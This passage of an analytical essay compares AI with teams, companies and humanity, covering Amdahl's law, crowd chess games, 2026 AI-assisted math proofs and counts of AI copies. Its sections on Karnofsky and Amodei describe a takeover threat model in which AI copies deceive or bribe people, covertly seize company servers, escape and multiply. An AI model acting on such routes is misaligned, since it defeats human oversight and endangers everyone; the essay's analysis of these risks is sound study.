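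A larger team can even be a disadvantage. Protecting a bank against fraudulent emails is largely a conjunctive task, because one careless employee may be enough to let a thief in, so each new hire gives the thief another chance. An AI that could deceive only the most gullible tenth of employees might still get into almost every large bank.

Most big projects mix these kinds of task, and people divide the work. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, the video maker Robert Miles gives the example of SpaceX, which can design a better rocket than any single engineer. One person knows engines, another aerodynamics and another electronics. Miles argues that this makes a company superhumanly broad but not superhumanly good at any one part. The company resembles the composite human, but is real rather than hypothetical.

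Miles also simulated a task that nobody can divide. Everyone suggests an idea, and the group keeps the best one. The quality of each person's ideas averages 100 and varies on a bell curve. Miles gives its standard deviation as 20, but the gains he reports, about 25% for 100 people and 35% for 1,000, fit a standard deviation of about 10. The expected results for both are easy to calculate:

| People suggesting an idea | Best idea, standard deviation 10 | Best idea, standard deviation 20 |
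|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 106 | 111 |
| 100 | 125 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 164 | 228 |

With either figure, going from a thousand people to everyone on Earth only doubles the group's lead over one person. On an additive task, the same increase would multiply the group's output by eight million.

Even this overestimates groups, as Miles says. People who share an education tend to have the same ideas, so a thousand of them don't make a thousand independent attempts. The group must also recognise the best idea. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by move 37 in one game, which an expert commentator first thought was a mistake. Miles thinks a company of Go experts would almost certainly have rejected the move if an employee had suggested it.

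This limit matters less when ideas are easy to test. A drug company can try a compound on cells in a dish without understanding why it would work. The limit matters more in military or political strategy, where people may not learn that they rejected the best plan until it is too late to use it.

### Kasparov against the world

In 1999 Microsoft organised a chess game between Kasparov, then widely considered the world's best player, and a World Team open to the public. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on the team's moves as Black. Each pair of moves took two days, which gave the team time to argue on a message board. Four young players recommended moves, and many voters used chess programs. Kasparov, who occasionally consulted two other players, won after 62 moves and four months.

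The crowd played far better than a typical member could have. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, found a new idea on the tenth move that made the game much harder for Kasparov. She then recorded every suggested line of play and the replies that refuted it, so volunteers didn't repeat one another's work. The search for good moves was thus partly additive. Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

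Choosing the move was a disjunctive task, and the crowd eventually failed at it. The voters followed Krush on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On the 54th, three of the four advisers recommended moves that would have kept the game level, as complete computer analysis later showed. The voters had good reason to trust Krush, however, and chose Krush's suggestion, which lost the game.

Other champions have played similar games.

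| Year | Champion | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Anatoly Karpov | Internet voters | Karpov won |
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | Over 50,000 | Kasparov won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | About 70,000 | Anand won |
| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | About 143,000 | Draw |

Anand took 29 days to beat the crowd, according to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Carlsen's game lasted six and a half weeks and started from a randomised position, which makes memorised openings much less useful. Carlsen told Chess.com that the crowd had played "very, very sound chess" (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*).

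The size of the crowd probably doesn't explain the draw. If playing strength followed a bell curve, increasing the number of players from 50,000 to 143,000 would raise the expected strength of the best player by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The crowd may have been better organised, or may have played safely.

Four publicity events are weak evidence about groups in general, but they do count against the idea that a big enough crowd must beat any individual. The champions were each only slightly stronger than the next few players in the world, yet they never lost to tens of thousands of people.

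### When beating the best person means beating the team

A machine beats a team if its lead over the team's best member is larger than the team's lead over that member. On a conjunctive task, or on a disjunctive task with one attempt each, the team has no lead over its best member, so a machine that beats the best member also beats the team. On an additive task, the team's lead is the other members' combined output, so a machine that is only slightly better than the best person will lose to any two competent people.

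Most projects fall between these extremes, because some steps can happen at the same time and others have to wait. Suppose n equally good experts work on a project, and a share p of the work consists of steps that one person must do in sequence. If the team shares the rest perfectly, it works faster than one expert by a factor of

team's speed-up = 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p) ÷ n)

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, implies that the part of a task that can't be divided limits how much faster a team can finish it than one expert. A single machine that does work of the same quality finishes before the team only if its speedup over one expert is greater than the team's.

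| Share of the work done in sequence | Speed needed to beat 2,000 experts | Speed needed to beat 20,000 experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 times one expert | 20,000 times |
| 1% | 95 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| All | Any lead | Any lead |

If a tenth of a project has to be done in sequence, adding people to an already large team hardly speeds it up. A machine that thinks ten times as fast as the best chemist would finish such a project at about the same time as a drug company's 2,000 chemists, and hiring 18,000 more would barely help the company. If the 2,000 chemists could divide all of the work, the machine would take 200 times as long as they would.

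The calculation ignores the time people spend in meetings, which favours the team, and treats every step as thinking, which favours the machine. If the sequential part of drug development is a two-year clinical trial, faster thinking doesn't shorten it.

Slow experiments also cause trouble for DeepMind's definition, under which the AI should finish in perhaps a tenth of the experts' time. If the experts spend two of their ten years waiting for patients to recover or crops to grow, an AI that can't avoid the wait will be at most five times as fast, however intelligent it is, and will miss the suggested speed. For purely mental work, the requirement makes sense but is demanding. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, a single machine would need about 100 times an expert's speed.

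If an AI surpasses the best human, that is strong evidence that it could outplay a company at chess, but very little evidence that it could out-produce the company. For most real projects, whether it could do so depends on p, which people seldom measure.

### Whether companies are superintelligences

Companies already do things that no individual can, so some people argue that superintelligence is nothing new. According to Miles, some of them think companies are as dangerous as a hostile AI would be and need much tighter control. Others think companies have made us rich with fairly minor side effects, so a superintelligent machine should be nothing to fear.

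Bostrom denied in 1998 that companies count as superintelligences. One of his reasons was that they "are not intellects". This is hard to assess, because he allowed a set of networked computers to count as an intellect and didn't explain why networked people couldn't. His other reason was that companies do much worse than one brain in many fields. This is easier to test but too strong, because a company that can delegate need not do worse than its best employee at anything. For example, it can have its best talker handle a conversation. But that doesn't make the company "much smarter than the best human brains" at conversation, so it still doesn't meet his definition.

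The fullest case against the comparison is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He agrees that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer, but argues that a corporation the size of Microsoft, told to win at Go in 2010, could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. He thinks a company's overall strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their chief executive.

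Yudkowsky also asks whether companies are efficient, meaning that people can't predict their errors. A large company's share price is efficient, but the company isn't, since the price often falls after the company does something stupid. Outsiders can frequently see a better strategy for the company. A few companies have run internal markets in which employees bet on future events, but no known method combines people's strategic judgement as well as markets combine their predictions.

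Speed is another difference. Miles separates throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to respond. A company can have superhuman throughput but can't react faster than the people in it, and usually reacts more slowly. Miles thinks this is a large part of why governments can control companies. A machine could have the advantage in both throughput and latency.

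Yudkowsky adds that companies face rivals and governments made up of equally intelligent people, and that executives and employees have interests of their own. A manager may refuse to break the law for the company's benefit because the manager would go to prison. Copies of one AI might not have such conflicts of interest. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to infer from companies that superintelligent machines would be harmless.

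These arguments work well against that inference. The claim about strategy is weaker, because it rests mainly on games and a general impression of how companies behave. Military staffs and intelligence agencies do strategic work that can be divided among many people, such as collecting information, checking supplies and planning for many possible events. A brilliant general without a staff would probably lose a modern war to a competent one with a good staff.

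*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* treats organisations as intelligent because economists can model them as having preferences and because they are powerful at achieving their aims. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, objected that organisations are less versatile than people. Google doesn't usually write the best novels or compose the best music. If it hired the best novelist, it would be exactly as good at novels as that person.

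AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* calls companies superintelligent "only in a limited sense". That seems right when they are compared with individuals, whom they outperform at some tasks and roughly match at others. Under DeepMind's definition, a company without AI is very unlikely to qualify, because the definition requires a system to outperform the best that any group of about the company's size could do.

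A company that uses AI is harder to classify. Miles assumes for simplicity that companies don't use any, while the essay on organisations counts a company's information technology as part of the company. On that view, the first company to own a superintelligent machine would itself become a superintelligence, even if its employees contributed nothing. Whether people had lost control would depend on whether the employees could still overrule the machine, which the company's combined ability wouldn't show.

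## Smarter than all of humanity: three meanings

"Smarter than all humans" can mean smarter than each individual human or smarter than all humans combined. A third meaning lies between these two.

Suppose a chemist, a lawyer and a chess player each score 90 in their own field and 30 in the other two. A machine that scores 70 in all three has a higher average than any of them, so it is smarter than each person individually, but each of them still beats it in their own field. To beat the composite human, it has to score more than 90 in every field. Even then it might do worse than humanity working together, because eight billion people can divide up the work and use laboratories, libraries and universities. Ngo's (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI has to outperform humanity working together, and Bostrom applies a similar standard when he compares an AI with the rest of civilization.

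### Who uses which meaning

Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. They want a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The one-sentence statement doesn't define the term, but a paragraph of context below it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". One signatory used nearly the same words in Asia Times.

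The phrase compares abilities task by task, so it most naturally means the composite human. A reader could also take it to mean humanity working together. A ban read that way would let a company build a machine that beat every living expert at everything, as long as people could still outperform it together. The context paragraph lists loss of control and human extinction among the dangers, so the signatories probably want the ban to apply before AI reaches that point.

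Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the same institute, uses the words differently. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he explains "full" AGI by asking readers to picture one person who combines the ten most capable people they know of, speaks 100 languages and never tires. This is the composite human again, so Aguirre's AGI is nearly what the Statement's signatories call superintelligence, and the main difference is that their wording includes "significantly".

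Aguirre reserves "superintelligence" for a machine capable of intellectual feats that "no human or even collection of humans" can perform. Humanity is a collection of humans, so this is the third meaning. The wording leaves the range of tasks less clear, since a machine might qualify by proving a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove, even if it were useless at everything else. Aguirre's table of definitions excludes such a machine by requiring superiority over collective human expertise in all domains.

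Elon Musk gives separate dates for AI surpassing any one person and surpassing everyone combined. In April 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*, he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025 and expected the "total amount of sentient compute" to exceed all humans in five years. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026* quotes him giving a later first date at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. He said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031. Fortune reported that he was "confident" about 2030.

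Musk's two dates are at least three years apart. Going from one person's intelligence to eight billion people's takes 33 doublings, if intelligence adds up. A single machine's intelligence would have to double every five or six weeks to do that in three or four years. Musk is more likely to be counting all the AI in the world, as his phrase "total amount" suggests.

However, adding up brainpower is a poor way to measure what humanity can do. The world's population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to about eight billion now, but eight billion people with the knowledge of 1800 could not have cured tuberculosis or landed on the Moon.

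### Chollet's case for civilization

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that a brain achieves little by itself. He wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and that people with extremely high IQs don't gain extreme power over their circumstances. In his view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people.

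Chollet then argued against Good's intelligence explosion. He wrote that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence alone, though civilization may do it through the contributions of countless people. In his view, a machine with a better brain than ours would be one more contributor to civilization, and could not build its own successor alone any more than one of us could. He added that civilization has been improving itself for a long time, with steady, linear progress and no explosion.

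If Chollet is right, a machine could be smarter than each of us, and even beat the composite human, without coming close to humanity as a whole. Mind Matters (2018), a website sceptical of claims about AI, asked why people who can't design an intelligence should expect to design a machine that can. But Chollet's claim was about individuals, and he expected civilization to build superhuman AI. The website mistakenly applied his claim to humanity as a whole.

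Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He thought the lives of geniuses were weak evidence because human brains are all about the same size and speed. Even the physicist and mathematician John von Neumann didn't have a brain a hundred times larger than everyone else's. The cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket likewise doesn't show that humans can't build one.

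Yudkowsky's best example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. It started with none of the knowledge that human players had built up over many centuries in books, schools and game records, and after three days it played far better than any human. Chollet's argument seems to need a general rule that no single agent can go much further on a problem than civilization has, and AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample. Yudkowsky asked what made designing AI different from Go.

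AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can surpass all of humanity on some problems, but it can't show how many problems are like Go. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules immediately determine who won, whereas an AI that designs drugs has to wait for results from patients.

The two also disagreed about what slows research down. Chollet wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but could experiment only on computers, and guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold. By Amdahl's law, a fiftyfold gain means about 2% of the work takes as long as before. If that share, which neither of them had measured, were 20%, progress would be only five times faster.

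Yudkowsky disputed the claim that progress is linear by pointing to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. He broadly agreed that science had advanced at a steady pace in recent decades, but he blamed human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single unified machine. Crivello also objects to the claim of linear progress in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, though he loves the idea of civilization as an outer layer of the brain.

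### What cultural evolution adds

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected some of the best evidence for Chollet's side in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In one of his examples, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861 while living largely on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers skipped steps whose purpose nobody had explained to them, and probably poisoned themselves. They were intelligent, but they needed a recipe that generations of other people had worked out.

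Henrich also describes experiments that compared two-year-old children with chimpanzees. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning from others. This also supports Yudkowsky. Chimpanzees raised in human homes are surrounded by our culture but can absorb very little of it, so a difference between brains determines who can use civilization's knowledge.

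Chollet's comparison of a lone brain with a civilization is not a good fit for an AI trained on most of what people have published, because the AI has already absorbed much of that knowledge. Humanity still has the knowledge that nobody has written down, which in 1861 included how to cook the Australian fern nardoo, as well as its large population, laboratories and factories.

### Problems that had defeated whole fields

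To show that an AI is better than humanity at even one task, a test needs a problem that many capable people have seriously tried to solve, and an answer that others can check. Famous open problems in mathematics meet both conditions, and in 2026 AI helped solve three of them.

The first was a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A carefully scaled square grid gives somewhat more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought the maximum was n^(1+o(1)), with the exponent approaching 1 as n grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements, for arbitrarily large n, in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

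The points of a square grid can stand for complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these numbers with the whole numbers of ever larger number systems, which contain many more elements exactly 1 away from zero. It then projected the points back onto the plane.

Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and each commented on it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Noga Alon wrote that the AI had done what "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do". Thomas Bloom thought most human effort had gone into proving Erdős right. Finding the disproof required someone to doubt Erdős, spend a long time on an unpromising approach, and know the right parts of number theory. Few people, if any, had met all three conditions, so humanity had not tried as hard as eighty years of failure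 suggests.

Another of the nine, Timothy Gowers, proposed a way to measure how hard such a proof is to find. Suppose an expert would need k yes-or-no hints to reconstruct it, and then time t to finish the job. An expert with no hints could try every combination, so the difficulty is roughly

difficulty = 2^k + t

Each extra hint doubles the search, so an AI that can try a thousand times as many combinations as a person gains only about ten hints, since 2^10 is 1,024. Gowers suspected that the unit distance proof needed few hints, because many of its ideas were already in the literature. The first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to him. He guessed that the human proof of a related conjecture by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would have needed many more. On this view, the AI succeeded mainly by trying many combinations and drawing on a wide literature. Sébastien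 Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, similarly said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything "fundamentally new".

Luck is a less likely explanation, because another AI system repeated much of the work. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, found the central structure of OpenAI's solution after 15 rounds of exploration. However, the researchers who gave it the problem already knew that a solution existed. People also improved on the original result. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Will Sawin showed that the exponent can exceed 1.014.

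### Navier–Stokes and the argument over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that a large group of agents found the proof in 88 hours. A second model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

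Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars (*AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). If a mathematician costs $150,000 a year, $3 million pays for 20 years of one person's work. People had surely already put much more work than that into the problem.

OpenAI's staff helped the agents by giving different versions of the problem to different groups, moving agents over from other problems, and passing the most useful ideas between groups. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. Their proof relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years while most of the field was working on something else. The two had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but only with a rough outside force, so the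 missing step was to make the force smooth.

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved several related problems with help from various AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI had begun its effort after hearing rumours about them. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from the pair's work. OpenAI denies that either saw any of it before the pair released it, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

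Whoever is right about the data, the rumour was a valuable hint in Gowers's sense, because it suggested that such a problem was within reach. It is also hard to find a side in this race that was purely human or purely AI. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger Navier–Stokes result that needs no outside force, again with a lot of help from AI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

One objection to successes like these is that AI companies try many problems and announce only the ones they solve. In September, OpenAI had its agents work on every open Millennium Prize problem, and that week they solved only Navier–Stokes.

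The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, is a better test because people had chosen it in advance. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, called it the result that people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had greatly improved a related result. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters expected one around 2035.

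Alpöge released the proof, which he had worked on with Claude, on November 20. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day, before anyone could have read it all.

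The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof was checked. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several independent programs then checked the logic. Two more tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Mathlib. This last check matters because a proof of a slightly different statement would not be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

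The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, stressed Alpöge's contribution. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that AGI would not have needed a human guide. The first claim is plausible, although nobody has tested it. The second sets a standard for AGI that no person has ever met. A machine could match the median skilled adult at every profession, which would make it AGI by Morris and colleagues' definition, and still make no progress on the Riemann hypothesis.

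Marcus is right that the winner was a partnership. It did better than mathematicians had managed to in 167 years, but a comparison between AI and humanity has to count Alpöge on one side or the other.

### From one problem to every task

All three proofs drew on human work. The unit distance proof used theorems about number systems that mathematicians had known for decades, and Alpöge described the Riemann argument as a descendant of one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. The results are still impressive next to what people had done, because people had the same literature and had not found the answers. But AI went beyond humanity in these cases only by starting from what humanity had written. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, rebuilt and surpassed human knowledge of Go from the rules alone. No AI has yet done that for mathematics, and cutting off a model's internet access during a run doesn't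 test whether it can, because the model has already learned much of the literature in training.

The results cover very few kinds of task. A feat beyond any collection of humans, as Aguirre puts it, no longer seems distant, at least for AI working with a few people. The claim that AI outperforms humanity across all domains is far larger, and three proofs are little evidence for it. The best models that autumn still made mistakes on ordinary office work.

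Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including the design of better AI. Hacking would fit that description much better than political strategy, because an AI can find out within seconds whether it has broken in.

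## One system or a million copies: what is counted as the AI

About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). An agent is one running session of a model that can carry out tasks by itself. The proof shows what 10,000 agents can do with some steering from OpenAI's staff, but one agent might not have been able to do the same, even with much more time.

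A definition that refers to "a system" leaves open whether the AI is one copy, a group of copies or every copy a developer is running for all its customers. This choice can cancel out a change of comparison class, such as from one person to a team. If a model is exactly as good as a typical chemist and works at the same pace, one copy matches one chemist, and 2,000 copies match the imagined drug company's whole team if they cooperate as well as people do.

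DeepMind's definition of superintelligence compares possibly millions of AI instances with tens of thousands of human experts. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. On that route, a model might reach superintelligence without any copy becoming more capable.

Counting more agents as one AI also raises that AI's cost. The Navier–Stokes agents worked a total of 880,000 hours, so if the computing cost $3 million, each agent cost about $3.40 an hour. That is much less than a mathematician is paid, but a definition that ignores cost would treat the whole $3 million group and one agent working for an hour as the same AI.

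### Speed, copying and shared experience

Ten copies of a model do as much work in a day as one copy that runs ten times as fast, but the fast copy is more useful because it also speeds up steps that have to happen in order. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 copies at human speed, or fewer copies at higher speed. Amdahl's law gives these results for a project in which a tenth of the work can't be divided:

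| Copies | Speed of each | Speed-up over one person if all the work can be divided | Speed-up if a tenth can't be divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Human | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 10 times human | 1,000 times | 92 times |
| 10 | 100 times human | 1,000 times | 526 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times human | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

A drug company can hire fewer chemists, but it can't make the remaining ones think faster. An AI developer can run fewer copies of a system and make each one faster, but only up to a point, because there is a limit to how quickly a chip can produce a single answer.

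Copying also maintains quality as numbers grow. The two-thousandth chemist an employer hires is probably worse than the first, but every copy of an AI is as good as the original, and nobody has to spend ten years training it. On an additive task, the earlier team of three people beat a single machine by 18 to 11, but three copies of the machine would score 33. However, the copies also share any weakness in the original.

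Copies of a model share everything it learned in training, but they don't automatically share what each experiences afterwards. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues ran teams of nine agents on the same model. The agents shared neither their reasoning nor their chat histories and, like colleagues in an office, could pass on information only through messages or saved files. Bostrom suggests that copies could exchange memories directly, which would remove this limit, but these teams did not work that way.

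### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), sets the ability of each copy and the number of copies separately. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI and summarises it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition fills the six places like this:

| Place | Amodei's "powerful AI" |
|---|---|
| Comparison class | Individual people |
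| Standard | A Nobel Prize winner, or the most capable people in the world for work done through a computer |
| Margin | Smarter, or more skilled |
| Range of tasks | Most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing, and whatever a person can do working remotely |
| AI side | One copy for ability, millions of copies for quantity |
| Conditions | 10 to 100 times human speed, on tasks that take hours, days or weeks; no limit on cost |

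Separating ability from quantity makes the definition easier to check. A model might outperform every Nobel Prize winner but be so expensive that only fifty copies could run. It would meet the ability requirement but not the quantity requirement. A cheap model with average abilities would meet only the quantity requirement.

The quantity is still vague. Two million copies at ten times human speed do as much thinking as 20 million people, while nine million at a hundred times human speed do as much as 900 million. Amodei adds that slow software or the physical world may limit the copies.

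Amodei uses different figures when he discusses the dangers. He asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country of 50 million people appears, each "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", whereas his definition only requires a copy to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He also says that AI systems can run "hundreds of times faster" than people, though the definition stops at a hundred, and then assumes that the new country takes ten mental actions for each of ours. At that ratio, the country does as much thinking as 500 million people, and at a hundred to one it would do as much as five billion, roughly the world's working-age population.

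Amodei thinks such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He accepts that the analogy is imperfect, since the geniuses might have any motives, including complete obedience. The word "country" is another difficulty, because countries have governments that can direct their people towards a common aim, while Amodei's definition also allows every copy to work independently on an unrelated task. A million copies that each help a different customer with their taxes would not pose the security threat that a country could, unless something coordinated them.

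### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity even if none of the AI systems were geniuses. He assumes that AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities are working together to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed, not whether or why they would try.

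His AI can do more or less any intellectual task that a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies would earn money to rent more computers and would find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number could quickly reach billions.

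People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests they might bribe, threaten or deceive people into renting property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. They could then develop weapons, build robots and break into other computers until they could overpower everyone else. He returned to the argument a year later in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

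He thinks keeping the number of copies low would not solve the problem. If human-level AI ran on only a tiny share of the world's computers, an escaped copy could break into some of the other computers and multiply there with little competition.

Karnofsky's argument needs a "human-level" AI that can do more than a median adult. He begins with an AI that can do roughly what "a human" can, and later gives each copy skills like those of "unusually highly paid humans", including scientists, software engineers and financial traders. This follows from his starting assumption that the AI can do any remote job, since that includes the best-paid ones. But nobody can do every remote job, so each copy is already something like the composite human, limited to computer work.

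### Checking the number of copies

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that each copy needs 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so

copies running for a year = 10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 317 million

His comparisons hold up. Google's parent company had about 156,000 employees at the end of 2021, so 317 million copies would be about 2,000 times its staff (he said over 1,000 times). They would be about 150 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces (he said over 100 times). Using his figure of five billion for the world's working-age population, they would be about 6% of it (he said 5–10%).

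He was too cautious in one respect, because copies don't sleep. Each could work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so his 317 million copies would work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees, about a quarter of the working-age population.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs to run, though. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but his figure for running a copy is a tenth of that report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same training run, the number of copies falls to 32 million. Karnofsky points out that using all of Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies than he assumed, because training would also take more computing power, but the AI would arrive later.

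The 317 million figure also measures total work, so that many copies could not necessarily run at the same time. If training took three months, the same computers could run 1.3 billion copies for three months. If it took two years, they could run 160 million copies for two years. If the copies had to act within a week of release, more of them could take part after the three-month training run, although the total computing is the same in both cases.

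Estimates based on real hardware are in the same broad range. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that a company with OpenAI's hardware could run about seven million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. These "workers" replace people only on tasks that AI can already do. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on all the AI chips that could be built with the memory makers expect to ship from 2025 through 2027. Agents based on the most capable models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Cheaper models could supply 1.9 billion agents, which could work as many hours as eight billion full-time employees.

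The second estimate covers the whole industry, so it exceeds what any one developer controls. It also counts hours of work without adjusting for quality. Karnofsky assumes AI that can do every remote job, which today's agents can't. If a human-level model needs more computing power per copy than current models do, the same chips will run fewer copies of it.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. Karnofsky's 317 million copies would have to grow 16-fold to equal the world's working-age population. That would take a little under two years if capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, and almost three years at 2.6-fold. Genewein and colleagues use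 a faster rate of ten times a year. They multiply the yearly gains from better hardware (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient software (3 times), then round down. If this lasted ten years, every copy that can run today could become ten billion copies, more than one for each person alive.

They also say it might not, because more advanced models may need more computing per copy and developers may spend their computing on research. The number of copies matters a great deal either way. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 attempt to estimate that number, suggests that a hundred million AGIs as productive as typical American workers would have an effect similar to doubling the country's workforce. That comparison slightly overstates the effect if the AGIs work ordinary hours, since the US had 135 million full-time workers, and greatly understates it if they work around the clock.

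### Whether the copies add up

Karnofsky argues that AIs might side with one another against people, in which case what matters is the "total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". He is replying to the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single AI could defeat the others. A total is the right measure only if the copies' efforts add up.

Copies of an AI system can divide some large projects by each taking one part, such as a file to translate or a security flaw to fix. The recent AI projects that Genewein and colleagues mention include one that translated 500,000 lines of software into another programming language in under two weeks, and one that found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux.

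The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to judge. If its 880,000 hours of work could be divided perfectly among the 10,000 agents, one agent would have needed 100 years. If 1% of the work had to be done in sequence, 10,000 agents were only 99 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have finished in about a year. The proof is good evidence that large groups of agents can work, but one success doesn't show how well 1,000 agents would have done, so it is poor evidence of how much the other 9,000 contributed.

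The same limit applies to the research that Karnofsky expects the copies to do. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, work that can't run in parallel could delay an explosion in progress even when AI has automated AI research and millions of virtual researchers are available.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n copies estimate the same quantity, such as the strength of an enemy's defences, and r is the correlation between any two copies' errors. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

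independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

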